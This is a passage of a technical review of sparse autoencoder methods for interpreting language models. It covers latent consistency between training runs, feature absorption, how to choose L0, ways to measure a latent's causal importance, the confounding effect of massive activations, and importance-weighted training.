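Rare latents are much less consistent between training runs than frequent ones. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, a small open model, from different random starting points. They paired the latents of two runs to make their directions agree as closely as possible. The 127 rarest latents, active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners. The average was 0.84 for the largest group, active between 54 and 1,200 times per million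 tokens, and 0.96 for the 33 most frequent latents.

A synthetic experiment by Song and colleagues suggests why. They generated data from 800 features in ten groups of unequal frequency and trained autoencoders with only 80 latents. The number of latents a group received grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.4, so a group twice as common as another received about 2.6 times as many. Rare groups had far too few latents for their features, and those latents learned mixtures that varied from run to run. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which latents go first to features with a large reconstruction share. The experiment does not show how much of the inconsistency in Pythia comes from scarce latents and how much from scarce training examples.

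Latents that are consistent across training runs can still be wrong. The incentive to mix correlated features is the same in every run, so two autoencoders with too low an L0 could learn the same wrong directions.

Sensitivity, another kind of reliability, is how often a latent activates on texts similar to those that usually activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 text snippets that activate a latent, had it write ten similar ones and counted how many of those activated the latent. Human judges found 79% of the generated snippets that didn't activate the latent indistinguishable from real activating examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves, so the failures were mostly due to the latents rather than to poor snippets.

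On Gemma Scope autoencoders, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents but only 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. To check whether the drop came from wider autoencoders having more rare latents, Tian and colleagues reweighted the latents so that every autoencoder had the same frequency distribution, and the drop remained. Within one autoencoder, sensitivity was almost unrelated to frequency (a correlation of −0.06). At a fixed width, autoencoders with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity, even after reweighting.

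Absorption is a plausible cause of the decline, because a wider autoencoder has more specific latents that can take over from general ones, but the study doesn't test this. The study also leaves out the rarest latents, since it required at least 15 examples of each in two million tokens. This requirement and a second filter, which removed latents that fail on shortened texts, together excluded 79% of latents at the largest width and 51% at the smallest.

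### Matryoshka autoencoders and newer penalties

A Matryoshka autoencoder orders its latents into nested groups, each of which must reconstruct the activation by itself. Jin and colleagues trained versions with five groups, containing the first 1/32, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and all of the latents. If the latent for "starts with S" is in the smallest group and the latent for "short" is not, the general latent has to be active on "short", because nothing else in the smallest group can supply that part of the activation.

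However, the inner groups of a Matryoshka autoencoder are narrow dictionaries, which are prone to hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose a modified Matryoshka design. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity declines with width in Matryoshka autoencoders too.

Jin and colleagues keep a single dictionary and add a penalty, C²R, computed over a whole batch. For each latent, the penalty uses the other latent whose direction is most similar. It adds the two latents' norms over the batch, where a norm is the square root of the sum of squared activations, and multiplies the total by the squared similarity of their directions, so perpendicular latents add nothing to the penalty.

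An example with 100 inputs shows how the norms reverse the incentive. A general feature is active on 25 of the inputs, and a specific feature is active on 5 of those 25. Both have size 1 when active.

| Charge over the batch | Separate latents | General latent absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of activations (L0) | 30 | 25 |
| Sum of activations (L1) | 30 | 27.1 |
| Sum of the two latents' norms | 7.24 | 7.63 |

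L0 and L1 favour absorption, while the norms favour separate latents. Multiplying by similarity makes the norms favour separate latents more strongly, because the absorbing latent points partly along the general one. The norms don't always favour separate latents, but the paper's condition for when they do held for 88% of the absorption pairs it checked.

The results below come from autoencoders with an L0 of 100. OrtSAE is an earlier method that penalises similar decoder directions directly. A KL score of 1 means that replacing the activations with their reconstruction leaves the language model's predictions unchanged.

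| Design | Absorption, Gemma-2-2B | Absorption, Llama-3-8B | KL score, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.9621 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.9615 |
| BatchTopK with C²R | 0.066 | 0.041 | 0.9628 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.9597 |

C²R removes about two thirds of the absorption in both models, without lowering the KL score in Gemma-2-2B. Its advantage over OrtSAE in that model is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals from five runs overlap. Jin and colleagues reject Matryoshka autoencoders because they reconstruct less well, but the difference is small, and in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B the two methods had the same KL score. Doubling the strength of C²R lowered absorption to 0.043, which is still higher than with Matryoshka, and reduced the KL score to 0.952. On these numbers, Matryoshka looks like the better choice for someone who mainly wants general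 latents without gaps.

Another approach changes the training data. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts co-occurrence patterns in the text so that the autoencoder can rely on them less, and reports consistently lower absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B.

### Choosing L0

*Sparse but Wrong* says that most public autoencoders have an L0 below 100 and that this is too low. The projection test and sparse probing both support this for the layers the paper examined. But the figure of 200 to 250 applies to an autoencoder with 32,768 latents on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, and there is no rule for converting it to another layer, width or model.

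An L0 that suits a hundred mixed tasks may be too high for a particular group of features. In the Gemma Scope autoencoders, the latents for first letters had the highest F1 scores at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues caution against inferring an optimal L0 from this, because the results varied between letters.

The best L0 also depends on what the latents are used for. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) scores autoencoders on artificial data in two ways, by how closely their directions match the true features and by how accurately they detect when each feature is active. Shi and colleagues report that the two scores peak at different values of L0. Someone who wants to steer a model by adding a latent's direction may therefore need a different L0 from someone who wants to detect a concept.

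If the correct L0 is unknown, it is safer to start too high than too low. *Sparse but Wrong* trained autoencoders on the 50-feature data while gradually changing L0 to the correct value of 11. Those that started at 20 learned the correct features, but those that started at 2 still had many wrong latents after 5,000 training steps at the correct value. The paper also tried using the projection score to adjust L0 automatically during training. This worked well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models, so for now a researcher has to train several autoencoders and compare them.

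Agreement between random seeds is a second check. Song and colleagues argue that it falls when L0 is too low or too high, whereas a TopK autoencoder's reconstruction keeps improving as L0 rises. But their basic synthetic test chose the active features at random, so it didn't include the correlations that cause mixing. The projection test is better suited to detecting mixing and needs only one training run per L0 value.

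JumpReLU autoencoders may make the sparsity level easier to set. On the 50-feature data, a wide range of λ values produced an L0 close to the true one. With BatchTopK, the researcher has to specify L0, and all latents share a single threshold.

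## How can a latent's importance to the language model be measured?

Anyone who wants to set penalties by importance needs to know how much the language model depends on a latent, as well as whether the latent's direction is right. The projection test and the comparison of random seeds help to check the direction, but they don't measure dependence. The available methods for measuring it change the latent's activation, or estimate the effect of changing it, and they can give quite different results for the same latent.

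### Five measures and what they assume

Zero ablation sets a latent's activation to zero, rebuilds the activation vector and runs the rest of the language model on the result. The rise in prediction loss measures the latent's importance. This method assumes that zero is a reasonable baseline. It usually is for a sparse latent, which is off most of the time, but a latent that is active on every token may never come near zero in normal use.

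Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a sample of text, so it leaves any constant part of the activation in place. A latent that is rarely active has an average close to zero, so mean ablation has nearly the same effect as zero ablation. For the imaginary second-half feature, zero ablation removes an activation of 4 on half of all tokens, while mean ablation changes the activation by 2 on every token.

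Ablation needs a separate run of the model for each latent, which is expensive with tens of thousands of them. Gradient times activation, a form of attribution patching, estimates every latent's effect from one forward and one backward pass. If L is the loss and z the activation, removing the latent should change the loss by about

−z × ∂L/∂z

This assumes that the slope ∂L/∂z stays the same all the way down to zero.

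Integrated gradients avoids that assumption by averaging the slope at several points between a baseline and the actual activation. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses a baseline of zero and ten steps. If only one component moves along this path, the result equals the effect of replacing it with its baseline value, apart from numerical error. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) uses the mean as the baseline and so reproduces mean ablation. If all latents move together from zero, their attributions add up to the total change in loss, but a single latent's share may differ from its ablation effect.

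Steering means adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activation vector, often on inputs where the latent is off, and recording how the output changes. This measures the effect of artificially increasing the latent, which may differ from its effect in normal text.

### A large activation with a small effect

Suppose the next token can only be one of two, and the model's score for the correct one exceeds its score for the other by

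s = 0.01a + 2b

where a and b are the activations of two latents with perpendicular directions. The probability of the correct token is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ). On this input, latent A has an activation of 10 and latent B an activation of 1, which gives s = 2.1 and a loss of 0.116. Over all text, A averages 9 and B averages 0.001.

| Measure | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 10 | 1 |
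| Rise in squared reconstruction error if removed | 100 | 1 |
| Zero ablation: rise in loss | 0.011 | 0.529 |
| Mean ablation: rise in loss | 0.001 | 0.528 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.011 | 0.218 |
| Integrated gradients, one latent moving from zero | 0.011 | 0.529 |
| Integrated gradients, both moving from zero | 0.028 | 0.550 |
| Steering: fall in loss if the activation doubles | 0.010 | 0.099 |

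Latent A adds 100 times as much to the reconstruction as latent B, but removing B raises the loss 46 times as much as removing A. All the causal measures rank B first, but they give different effect sizes. Gradient times activation gives B less than half its ablation effect, because the model is already confident at b = 1 and the loss rises more steeply as b falls. Averaging the slope at b = 0.25 and b = 0.75 gives a closer estimate of 0.522. Mean ablation gives A a tenth of the importance that zero ablation does, because A's activation here is close to its average.

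The choice of baseline also matters outside toy examples. *FlyHack* (2026) tests attribution methods on a model of the fly's visual system. The methods rank the important connections highly with any baseline, but their effect sizes are meaningful only for the intervention each method was built for. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient methods predict the effect of swapping in activations from a different input well, but predict the effect of zero ablation much worse.

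A gradient can also miss an important component altogether. The component may affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these two effects can cancel at the current activation. *AtP* (2024) traces false negatives in attribution patching to this cancellation, and reduces them by blocking the gradient through one later layer at a time.

### Why correlations predict interventions badly

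Researchers often look for the latents behind a behaviour by scoring how closely each latent's activation rises and falls with it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested whether these scores predict the effect of changing the latent. They used one public autoencoder for each of four models (GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) and eleven tasks, such as naming a country's capital or language. They measured the effect on the log-probability of the answer.

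In a simple example, two coordinates are always equal on natural text, and the output depends only on the second. A regression of the output on the first coordinate gives a slope of 1, even though changing that coordinate alone has no effect on the output. This lack of effect can't be detected from natural text, where the two coordinates never differ. It can be detected with a gradient, which depends on the model's computation as well as on the inputs that happen to occur.

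In the main comparison, single latents were removed on prompts that had not been used to choose them. When removal had a nonzero effect, gradient times activation correctly predicted the sign of the change in the output in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model. A linear probe, which regresses the output on the latent's signal at the last token, predicted the sign correctly in 17–35%.

The probe scores worse than guessing mainly because the study counts a prediction of no change as a miss. The probe predicts no change for any latent that is inactive at the last token, even if the latent has a large effect earlier in the prompt. Probes that average over all positions almost eliminate this problem, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the gradient's for 16–54% of latents and were several times too large.

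Gradients predicted the sign of an effect more reliably than its size. The average correlation between predicted and actual effects was above 0.94 in GPT-2 and Llama but about 0.6 in the two Gemma models. For small steering steps, the gradient's prediction was almost exact. When Guo, Li and Chen steered by five times a latent's maximum activation, the prediction was off by more than half its own size for about 65–74% of the latents chosen by an activation-based importance test.

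One of their prompts shows the same pattern as the two-latent example, but in a real model. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Removing the latent that the activation-based test ranked first moved the activations a distance of 97 but raised the probability only to 0.353. Removing the latent ranked 23rd moved them 24 and raised the probability to 0.403. They chose this case as an illustration after seeing the overall results, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

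### Ranking latents by their effect on the output

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, measured how much information about importance is lost when latents are ranked by activation alone. Their method, Gradient SAE, takes an existing autoencoder, multiplies each latent's activation by the gradient of the model's output and averages over the input. They tested it on Gemma 2 9B Instruct by turning off the top-ranked latents for each reading-comprehension question that the model answers correctly.

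| Latents turned off | Still correct, ranked by activation | Still correct, ranked by gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Top 1 | 95% | 80% |
| Top 10 | 92% | 51% |
| Top 30 | 75% | 38% |

Turning off the ten most strongly activated latents lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points, while turning off the ten with the highest gradient scores lowered it by 49. Turning off ten of the lowest-ranked latents left accuracy at about 98% under either ranking. Activation strength was therefore fairly reliable for finding latents that mattered little to the answer, but unreliable for finding those that mattered a lot.

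The same ranking helped less with steering. Shu and colleagues tried to make the model answer a different question about the same passage by replacing the top latents for the original question with those for the new one. Swapping ten latents worked 8.0% of the time using the gradient ranking and 4.6% using activations. Swapping more latents lowered both rates. Latents whose removal ruins an answer may not contain enough information to produce a different one.

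A latent that is easy to describe isn't necessarily useful for steering. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 autoencoders on three models, using five designs and six levels of L0. They scored interpretability by having a language model describe a latent and then predict where it activates. They scored steering by how well the output expressed the intended concept while remaining fluent and following the instruction.

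The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.298. If no scores tie, the more interpretable of two autoencoders also steers better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was 0.54 among autoencoders with an L0 of about 50 and −0.22 among those with an L0 of about 520. Both figures are uncertain because each is based on only 15 autoencoders.

They then kept only the latents whose amplification most changed the probability of the model's top next token. This roughly doubled the steering scores, which have a maximum of 2. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the score rose from 0.133 to 0.328. Their correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

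This result compares whole autoencoders. The interpretability score stayed the same after selection, so it describes a general sample of each autoencoder's latents rather than the ones that steer best. The individual latents with the strongest effects might still be easy to interpret. Wang and colleagues do show that an autoencoder's average interpretability is a poor predictor of how well its best latents steer.

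### When the most important latents are accidents of training

Even a direct ablation can give a misleading ranking of latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows this for models with massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few coordinates of the activation vector at a few token positions. Early layers produce these values largely regardless of the text. The values help create attention sinks, which are tokens that attract much of the model's attention whatever they mean. In the middle layers of the ten models studied, the values are so large that the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, accounts for 70–99.9% of the variance.

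For each model, they trained TopK autoencoders with an L0 of 64 and different random seeds. They ranked the latents by zero ablation and counted a latent as shared if another run had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, 47% of all latents were shared, but only 5.5% of the 50 most important ones were. In seven of the ten models, the most important latents were shared less often than latents overall. This was true only at the very top of the ranking, since 60% of GPT-2's top 300 latents were shared.

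This happens because an autoencoder can rebuild one direction in infinitely many ways. Suppose the massive activation has size 100 along a direction v. A single latent pointing along v can reproduce it. Two latents at 60 degrees to v, on opposite sides, can also reproduce it if each has an activation of 100. Their components along v add up to 100, and their sideways components, about 87 each, cancel.

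| Latents removed from the pair | Squared error along v | Squared error sideways |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| One | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Both | 10,000 | 0 |

When two latents' sideways components cancel, removing one latent leaves the other's sideways component uncancelled. Most of the resulting error lies in a direction where the original activation had no component. Ablation then gives the removed latent a high importance, but the damage comes from how the two latents happened to be arranged in training, and another run can produce different sideways directions.

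Two measurements support this account. About 1% of latents were partly aligned with the first principal component, and 0–2.6% of these were shared, while latents almost perpendicular to it were shared at the normal rate. Delisle and Tan also removed only the part of each top-50 latent perpendicular to the first principal component, leaving the reconstruction along that component intact. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this did 88–100% as much damage as removing the latents completely.

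### How the penalty changes the ranking

TopK does not favor the single latent over the pair, as long as the pair fits within the limit on active latents. An L1 penalty favors the single latent because its activation is 100, while the pair's activations total 200. In general, total activation is smallest when every active latent points along the direction it reconstructs, so the penalty determines which of many equally accurate solutions the autoencoder learns.

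Adding a small L1 penalty to the TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 raised sharing between seeds among the top 50 latents from 6.4% to 94.9%, while changing L0 and reconstruction error by less than 1% each. The number of partly aligned latents grew from 65 to about 1,300 per autoencoder. They still made up 73% of the top 50, but most of them now recurred between runs. Agreement between seeds therefore doesn't prove that the important latents are unrelated to the massive activation.

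Delisle and Tan then compared five designs. The table gives the percentage of the top 50 latents shared between runs. The top 50 come from a ranking of the 1,500 latents with the largest mean squared activation. The first column of percentages covers all the latents of the TopK autoencoder.

| Model | First component's share of variance | All latents, TopK | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
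|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 46 | 6 | 33 | 32 | 47 | 97 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 47 | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 66 | 56 | 62 | 61 | 99 | 97 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 63 | 10 | 14 | 12 | 86 | 98.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 58 | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76 | 79 | 97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 58 | 90 | 90 | 75 | 63 | 95 |

With ReLU and an L1 penalty, sharing was 95–100% in all eight models tested. Sharing varied widely between models for gated autoencoders, which penalize only the gate's signal. When the team also penalized the activations used in the reconstruction, sharing on GPT-2 rose from 11% to 98%.

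The JumpReLU column may not apply to the design in *Jumping Ahead*, which trains the thresholds with a penalty for each active latent. The version in the column resets the thresholds periodically instead. The penalty should favour one aligned latent over two partly aligned ones, although gradient descent might not find that solution.

### Bypassing the largest component

To stop the autoencoder from using latents on attention sinks, Delisle and Tan subtract the part of each activation vector that lies along the first principal component and train the autoencoder on the remainder. They add the part back before the language model continues, so the model keeps its attention sinks. Without the subtraction, about 63 of the 64 latents active on tokens with massive activations were at least slightly aligned with the component in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen.

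In the affected models, sharing among the top 50 rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error in reconstructing everything outside the first component also fell, by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% in the other models. This error had been hard to notice because the standard Qwen autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance, even though they missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

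Someone with an existing autoencoder can instead leave the aligned latents out of the ranking. This excludes 0.7–3.9% of the latents and raises sharing to 77.5–96%. In GPT-2, it lowers the average ablation effect of the top 50 latents from 0.097 to 0.013, so most of the apparent importance came from the excluded latents.

The new rankings also contain better latents for changing the model's behavior. The team tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by changing five latents from the top 50. Excluding the aligned latents raised the success rate from 0% to 32% in Pythia-1.4B and to 9% in GPT-2, but in Gemma-2-2B the rate was 64–65% either way.

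The Gemma models were exceptions. Their first component accounts for less of the variance, and zero ablation already selected mostly latents that recur. Of the top 50, 87% recurred in Gemma-2-2B and 92% in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 58% of all latents. But when the team ranked Gemma-2-9B's latents by gradient times activation instead, only 16% of the top 50 recurred, and the bypass raised this only to 46.5%. This may be partly because the gradient score adds up absolute effects, so a latent that helps on some tokens and does harm on others still scores highly, whereas in the ablation score the two effects cancel.

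A simpler fix for Llama-3.1-8B is to leave out the first position, where its massive activations mainly occur. This lowers the first component's share of variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen the share stays at 99.7%. The problem also varies between layers. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where the component accounts for only 11% of the variance, 96% of the top 50 were shared without any fix.

### Latents that match a feature but never fire for it

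Bal used the toy network that had represented 22 of its 32 features to test whether latents that point in the right direction also respond to the features they should represent. He trained two TopK autoencoders with 128 latents, a good one with an L0 of 4 and a deliberately poor one with an L0 of 13. For each feature, he found the latent with the most similar direction, ignoring sign, and removed it on inputs where only that feature was active.

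In the first run, 2 of the 22 matched latents in the good autoencoder (9%) and 17 of the 22 in the poor one (77%) never fired for their feature, so removing them had no effect. The paper's abstract describes the 77% as a share of features that pass the usual test of a good match, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, but in the detailed results only one of the 17 passed. A repeat with stricter control of the computation gives a fairer comparison: in the good autoencoder, all 22 features passed and 2 of their latents never fired, while in the poor one, 18 features passed and 3 latents never fired.

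All five of these silent matches come from opposite pairs of features. Features 1 and 8 point in almost exactly opposite directions, and the good autoencoder has one latent along that line. The latent fires every time feature 1 is active and never for feature 8, because a latent's activation can't be negative. Its similarity to feature 8 is 0.9997 if the sign is ignored. A comparison that kept the sign would not have matched the latent to feature 8. Delisle and Tan keep the sign when they match latents between runs.

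Steering gave a different result from ablation. When Bal forced the same latent to a negative value, the output for feature 8 rose 310 times as much as the other outputs moved on average. A researcher could use this direction to increase feature 8's output, even though the latent can't be used to detect the feature.

Bal also tested a public GPT-2 autoencoder on 83 concepts, estimating each concept's direction from example sentences. Only 7 concepts had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.5, and one of those latents never fired for its concept. Seven latents are too few to estimate how common the problem is in language models.

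### Ranking latents by frequency or activation size

Activation size is a reasonable first filter on a single input, since the most weakly active latents in the reading-comprehension test had almost no effect. But it only measures how much a latent contributes to the reconstruction. Multiplying it by the gradient accounts for how the language model uses the latent, and takes a single backward pass. The few latents that score highest are then worth ablating, checking for alignment with the first principal component, and comparing with a second seed.

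A latent's activation has to be multiplied by its gradient on each input before averaging. Guo, Li and Chen split a latent's average ablation effect into the product of its average activation and average slope, plus a correction for how the two vary together. Under zero ablation, the correction was larger than the product for 17–52% of latents, depending on the model, and gave the total effect the opposite sign from the product for 4–26%. A latent's average activation can therefore mislead even when its average gradient is known.

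This affects penalties as well as rankings. Weights based on average activation, like those of Chaudhry and colleagues, would probably give some of the lowest penalties to the latents that reconstruct a massive activation. Weights based on ablation scores would also give low penalties to many of these latents unless someone removed the first component beforehand. Methods that use gradients during training need to be checked for the same problem.

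Frequency measures how many tokens a latent could matter on, but not how much it matters on any of them. None of these studies tests frequency alone as a predictor of causal importance, and the rarest latents are the hardest to assess. Delisle and Tan ranked only latents active on more than about one token in a thousand, and measured their effects on roughly 33,000 tokens. The imaginary Django latent would have fallen below that cut-off and been active only about three times in the sample. To estimate the effect of a latent that rare, a researcher has to collect texts on which it is active and measure its effect there.

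## Can training treat features differently according to their importance?

Researchers don't know a language model's features or their importances in advance, so a training method that favours important features needs a stand-in for importance. In toy models such as Bal's, the researcher sets importance directly, as the weight on each feature's error. The methods researchers have tried on language models differ in which stand-in they use and which part of training they apply it to.

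| Method | What it changes | What it treats as important |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted autoencoder | The error on each coordinate of the activation vector | Coordinates with high variance |
| Adaptive elastic net autoencoder | The penalty on each latent | Latents with a high average activation |
| End-to-end autoencoder | The error term itself | Whatever changes the model's output |
| g-SAE | Which latents stay active | Strong activation and a large estimated effect on the loss |
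| Domain-specific or specialised autoencoder | The training text | Whatever is common in the chosen text |

Only end-to-end autoencoders and g-SAEs use a measure of causal importance.

### When an autoencoder can recover the features

The reweighted autoencoder comes from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They first ask when an autoencoder recovers the features themselves and not just the activation vector. As in the toy models, a network stores the feature values x as h = Wx. The autoencoder has no offsets and no sparsity penalty, and its decoder is the transpose of its encoder M:

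z = ReLU(Mh)

ĥ = Mᵀz

Recovery means that the latents z equal the feature values x, apart from their order and any spare latents that stay at zero.

Cui and colleagues prove that M = Wᵀ recovers the features as their sparsity S approaches one, if there are enough latents and no two features have a positive overlap. When S is close to one, almost every input has at most one active feature, and the ReLU removes any interference, as it does in the toy models. There is no such guarantee at lower sparsity, and they give two examples where recovery fails.

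In the first, one feature has its own dimension and two others point in opposite directions along a second dimension. The network stores the values (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) as h = (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8) = (0.5, 0.2), and the autoencoder's latents are (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second feature, which was the strongest, now looks weaker than the first, and the third has disappeared. The paper calls this feature shrinking. It happens without any penalty, so it differs from the shrinkage that L1 causes.

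A better autoencoder would not help here, because feature values of (0.5, 0.2, 0) would produce exactly the same h, and no method can distinguish the two cases from h alone. The toy network's own decoder would also output (0.5, 0.2, 0).

The second example has three features at 120 degrees to each other, and the values (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) are reconstructed as (0.3, 0, 0). Part of this error is avoidable. Equal amounts of all three features cancel, so (0.4, 0.2, 0) gives the same h. A method that searched for the best sparse combination could find (0.4, 0.2, 0), but a single encoder layer with weights Wᵀ doesn't.

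The theorem covers fewer features than a real autoencoder has latents. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can avoid positive overlap with one another. That limit is 1,536 for GPT-2 small, but the autoencoders Braun and colleagues trained on it had 46,080 latents. Cui and colleagues note that TopK or JumpReLU encoders could tolerate some positive overlap.

They also state that Wᵀ is the only solution when there are as many latents as features, but this isn't true without a sparsity penalty. Suppose four features form two opposite pairs along the two axes of a plane. Four latents rotated by 45 degrees from those axes still reconstruct every input exactly, although two of them respond to each feature. An L1 penalty would rule this out, because the rotated latents have a total activation of 1.41, compared with 1 for the correct ones.

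### Weights on coordinates

An autoencoder's loss can be low even when its latents are wrong. Let e = x − z be the error in the feature values. If M = Wᵀ, the autoencoder's loss is ‖We‖², which differs from the true error ‖e‖² by

eᵀ(WᵀW − I)e

The off-diagonal entries of WᵀW are the overlaps between features. In the first example, e is (0, 0.8, 0.8), so the true squared error is 1.28, but the autoencoder's loss is zero because the two errors cancel in h.

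Cui and colleagues try to narrow this gap by giving each coordinate of h its own weight γᵢ:

loss = Σ γᵢ²(hᵢ − ĥᵢ)²

One proposed rule keeps the weight near 1 for coordinates that carry a single feature and lowers it for coordinates that carry several, so that interference counts for less.

These weights apply to activation dimensions, whereas the importance weights in a toy model apply to features. A feature spread over many coordinates has no weight of its own, and changing one coordinate's weight affects every feature that uses that coordinate. Reweighting also can't fix the first example, because the reconstruction there is already perfect, so the weighted loss is zero whatever the weights are.

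In practice W is unknown, so Cui and colleagues use a coordinate's variance to estimate how close it is to carrying a single feature, and set γᵢ to the variance raised to a power α. They cite earlier work in which neurons with a single meaning fire rarely but vary a lot. However, this estimate fails in their first example. If the features are independent and each has variance v, the coordinate with one feature has variance v and the shared coordinate has variance 2v. With α = 1, the shared coordinate would get twice the weight of the other, but the rule requires it to get less.

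The weights also strengthen the bias towards whatever has a large reconstruction share. With α = 1, if one coordinate has ten times the variance of another, its squared error is weighted a hundred times as heavily, so leaving it out adds a thousand times as much to the loss. In a model with massive activations, most of the weight would go to the few coordinates that carry them.

Even so, the method improved the measure tested on language models, a score for how well a language model could describe each latent and predict where it fires. For TopK autoencoders with an L0 of 32, trained on all twelve layers of Pythia-160M, setting α = 1 raised the score in every layer, by 0.8 to 6.9 percentage points and by 3.8 on average. With α = 0.5, the average gain was 1.4 points and two layers got slightly worse. The score also rose on Llama-3-8B.

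The reason is unclear because the paper describes these runs inconsistently. It measures the variance of each latent but assigns one weight to each activation coordinate. For the language-model tests, it also reports only interpretability, so the results don't show whether the new latents matter more to the model's output.

The paper's vision experiment fits the theory better, because weighting coordinates makes more sense when the coordinates themselves have meanings. Cui and colleagues trained an image model with a method that gives some coordinates a single meaning. They then trained autoencoders on its activations and weighted each coordinate by how often its most strongly activating images belonged to the same class. With this weighting, the images that most strongly activated the autoencoders' latents were also more consistent in class.

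### Lower penalties for active latents

The adaptive elastic net autoencoder of Chaudhry and colleagues changes the penalty but not the reconstruction error. It is mainly meant to prevent feature starvation, in which many latents never fire. A ReLU passes no gradient when its input is negative, so a latent whose input is negative on every token stops learning.

Chaudhry and colleagues trace starvation to correlated directions. When two latents' directions are nearly the same, a tiny change in the activation vector can change which of them the L1 penalty prefers. A single encoder layer can't follow such abrupt changes, and training then tends to switch some latents off for good. They add a second penalty on squared activations to make the best activations change more smoothly:

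loss = ½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁Σ wᵢzᵢ + λ₂Σ zᵢ²

The weights wᵢ come from the adaptive lasso. After each batch, training updates a running average z̄ᵢ of each latent's activation, which includes the tokens where the latent is off. It then computes the average of z̄ over the most active 5% of latents, z̄_ref, and sets

wᵢ = (z̄_ref / z̄ᵢ)^γ

with γ = 0.5 in the Llama runs, and limits the result to between 0.01 and 10. All weights stay at 1 for the first 4,000 steps, because a useful latent with an unlucky start would otherwise get a high penalty before it had learned anything.

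The formula lowers the penalty for only the most active 5% of latents. Every other latent has an average below the reference, so its weight is above 1. The weight reaches its limit of 10 once the average falls to a hundredth of the reference. A latent that fires strongly once in ten thousand tokens can therefore have the same weight as one that only fires weakly on noise.

The table compares the method with TopK at similar values of L0. Dead latents are those that didn't fire in a window of 10,000 training steps.

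| Model and approximate L0 | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, adaptive | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 68% | 63% |
| Pythia-70M, 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 76% | 72% |
| Pythia-70M, 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 51% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 66% | 47% |

The adaptive method usually kept more latents alive, but it explained less of the variance except on artificial data in which all the directions shared a large common component. On that data it did better on both measures. In Llama at an L0 of about 128, it had three times as many live latents as TopK but reconstructed the activations less well.

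The comparison also favours the adaptive method because the TopK autoencoders were trained without the extra loss that Gao and colleagues use to revive dead latents. Chaudhry and colleagues left it out to equalise compute and to see whether their method could work without such aids. A researcher choosing between designs would want to compare the adaptive method with TopK as people normally train it.

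The adaptive weights probably don't explain the drop in dead latents. Chaudhry and colleagues write that their method penalizes highly active latents more strongly, but their formula penalizes them less. The penalty on squared activations is a likelier cause. If one latent supplies an activation of 1, this penalty is λ₂, but if two latents with the same direction supply half each, it is λ₂/2. The squared penalty therefore keeps near-duplicates alive, which reduces the number of dead latents without representing any new features. Chaudhry and colleagues didn't test whether the extra latents are interpretable.

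They also prove that, under idealised conditions, the method finds all the true features and removes shrinkage. The proof assumes that every true feature's average activation stays above some positive constant and that the running averages converge to their true values. Rare features come closest to violating the first condition. Some shrinkage remained in the Pythia run with an L0 of about 128, where the size of the reconstruction was 88% of the original, against 95% for TopK.

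### Training on the change in output

End-to-end autoencoders, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2024, don't need an importance estimate for each latent. During training, the autoencoder's output replaces the activation vector, and the language model completes its forward pass from there. The loss is the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and the original ones, plus an L1 penalty. The language model's weights stay fixed.

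The two-latent example from the previous section shows how this weights errors. There, the score for the correct token was s = 0.01a + 2b. For small errors Δa and Δb in the two activations, the KL divergence is approximately

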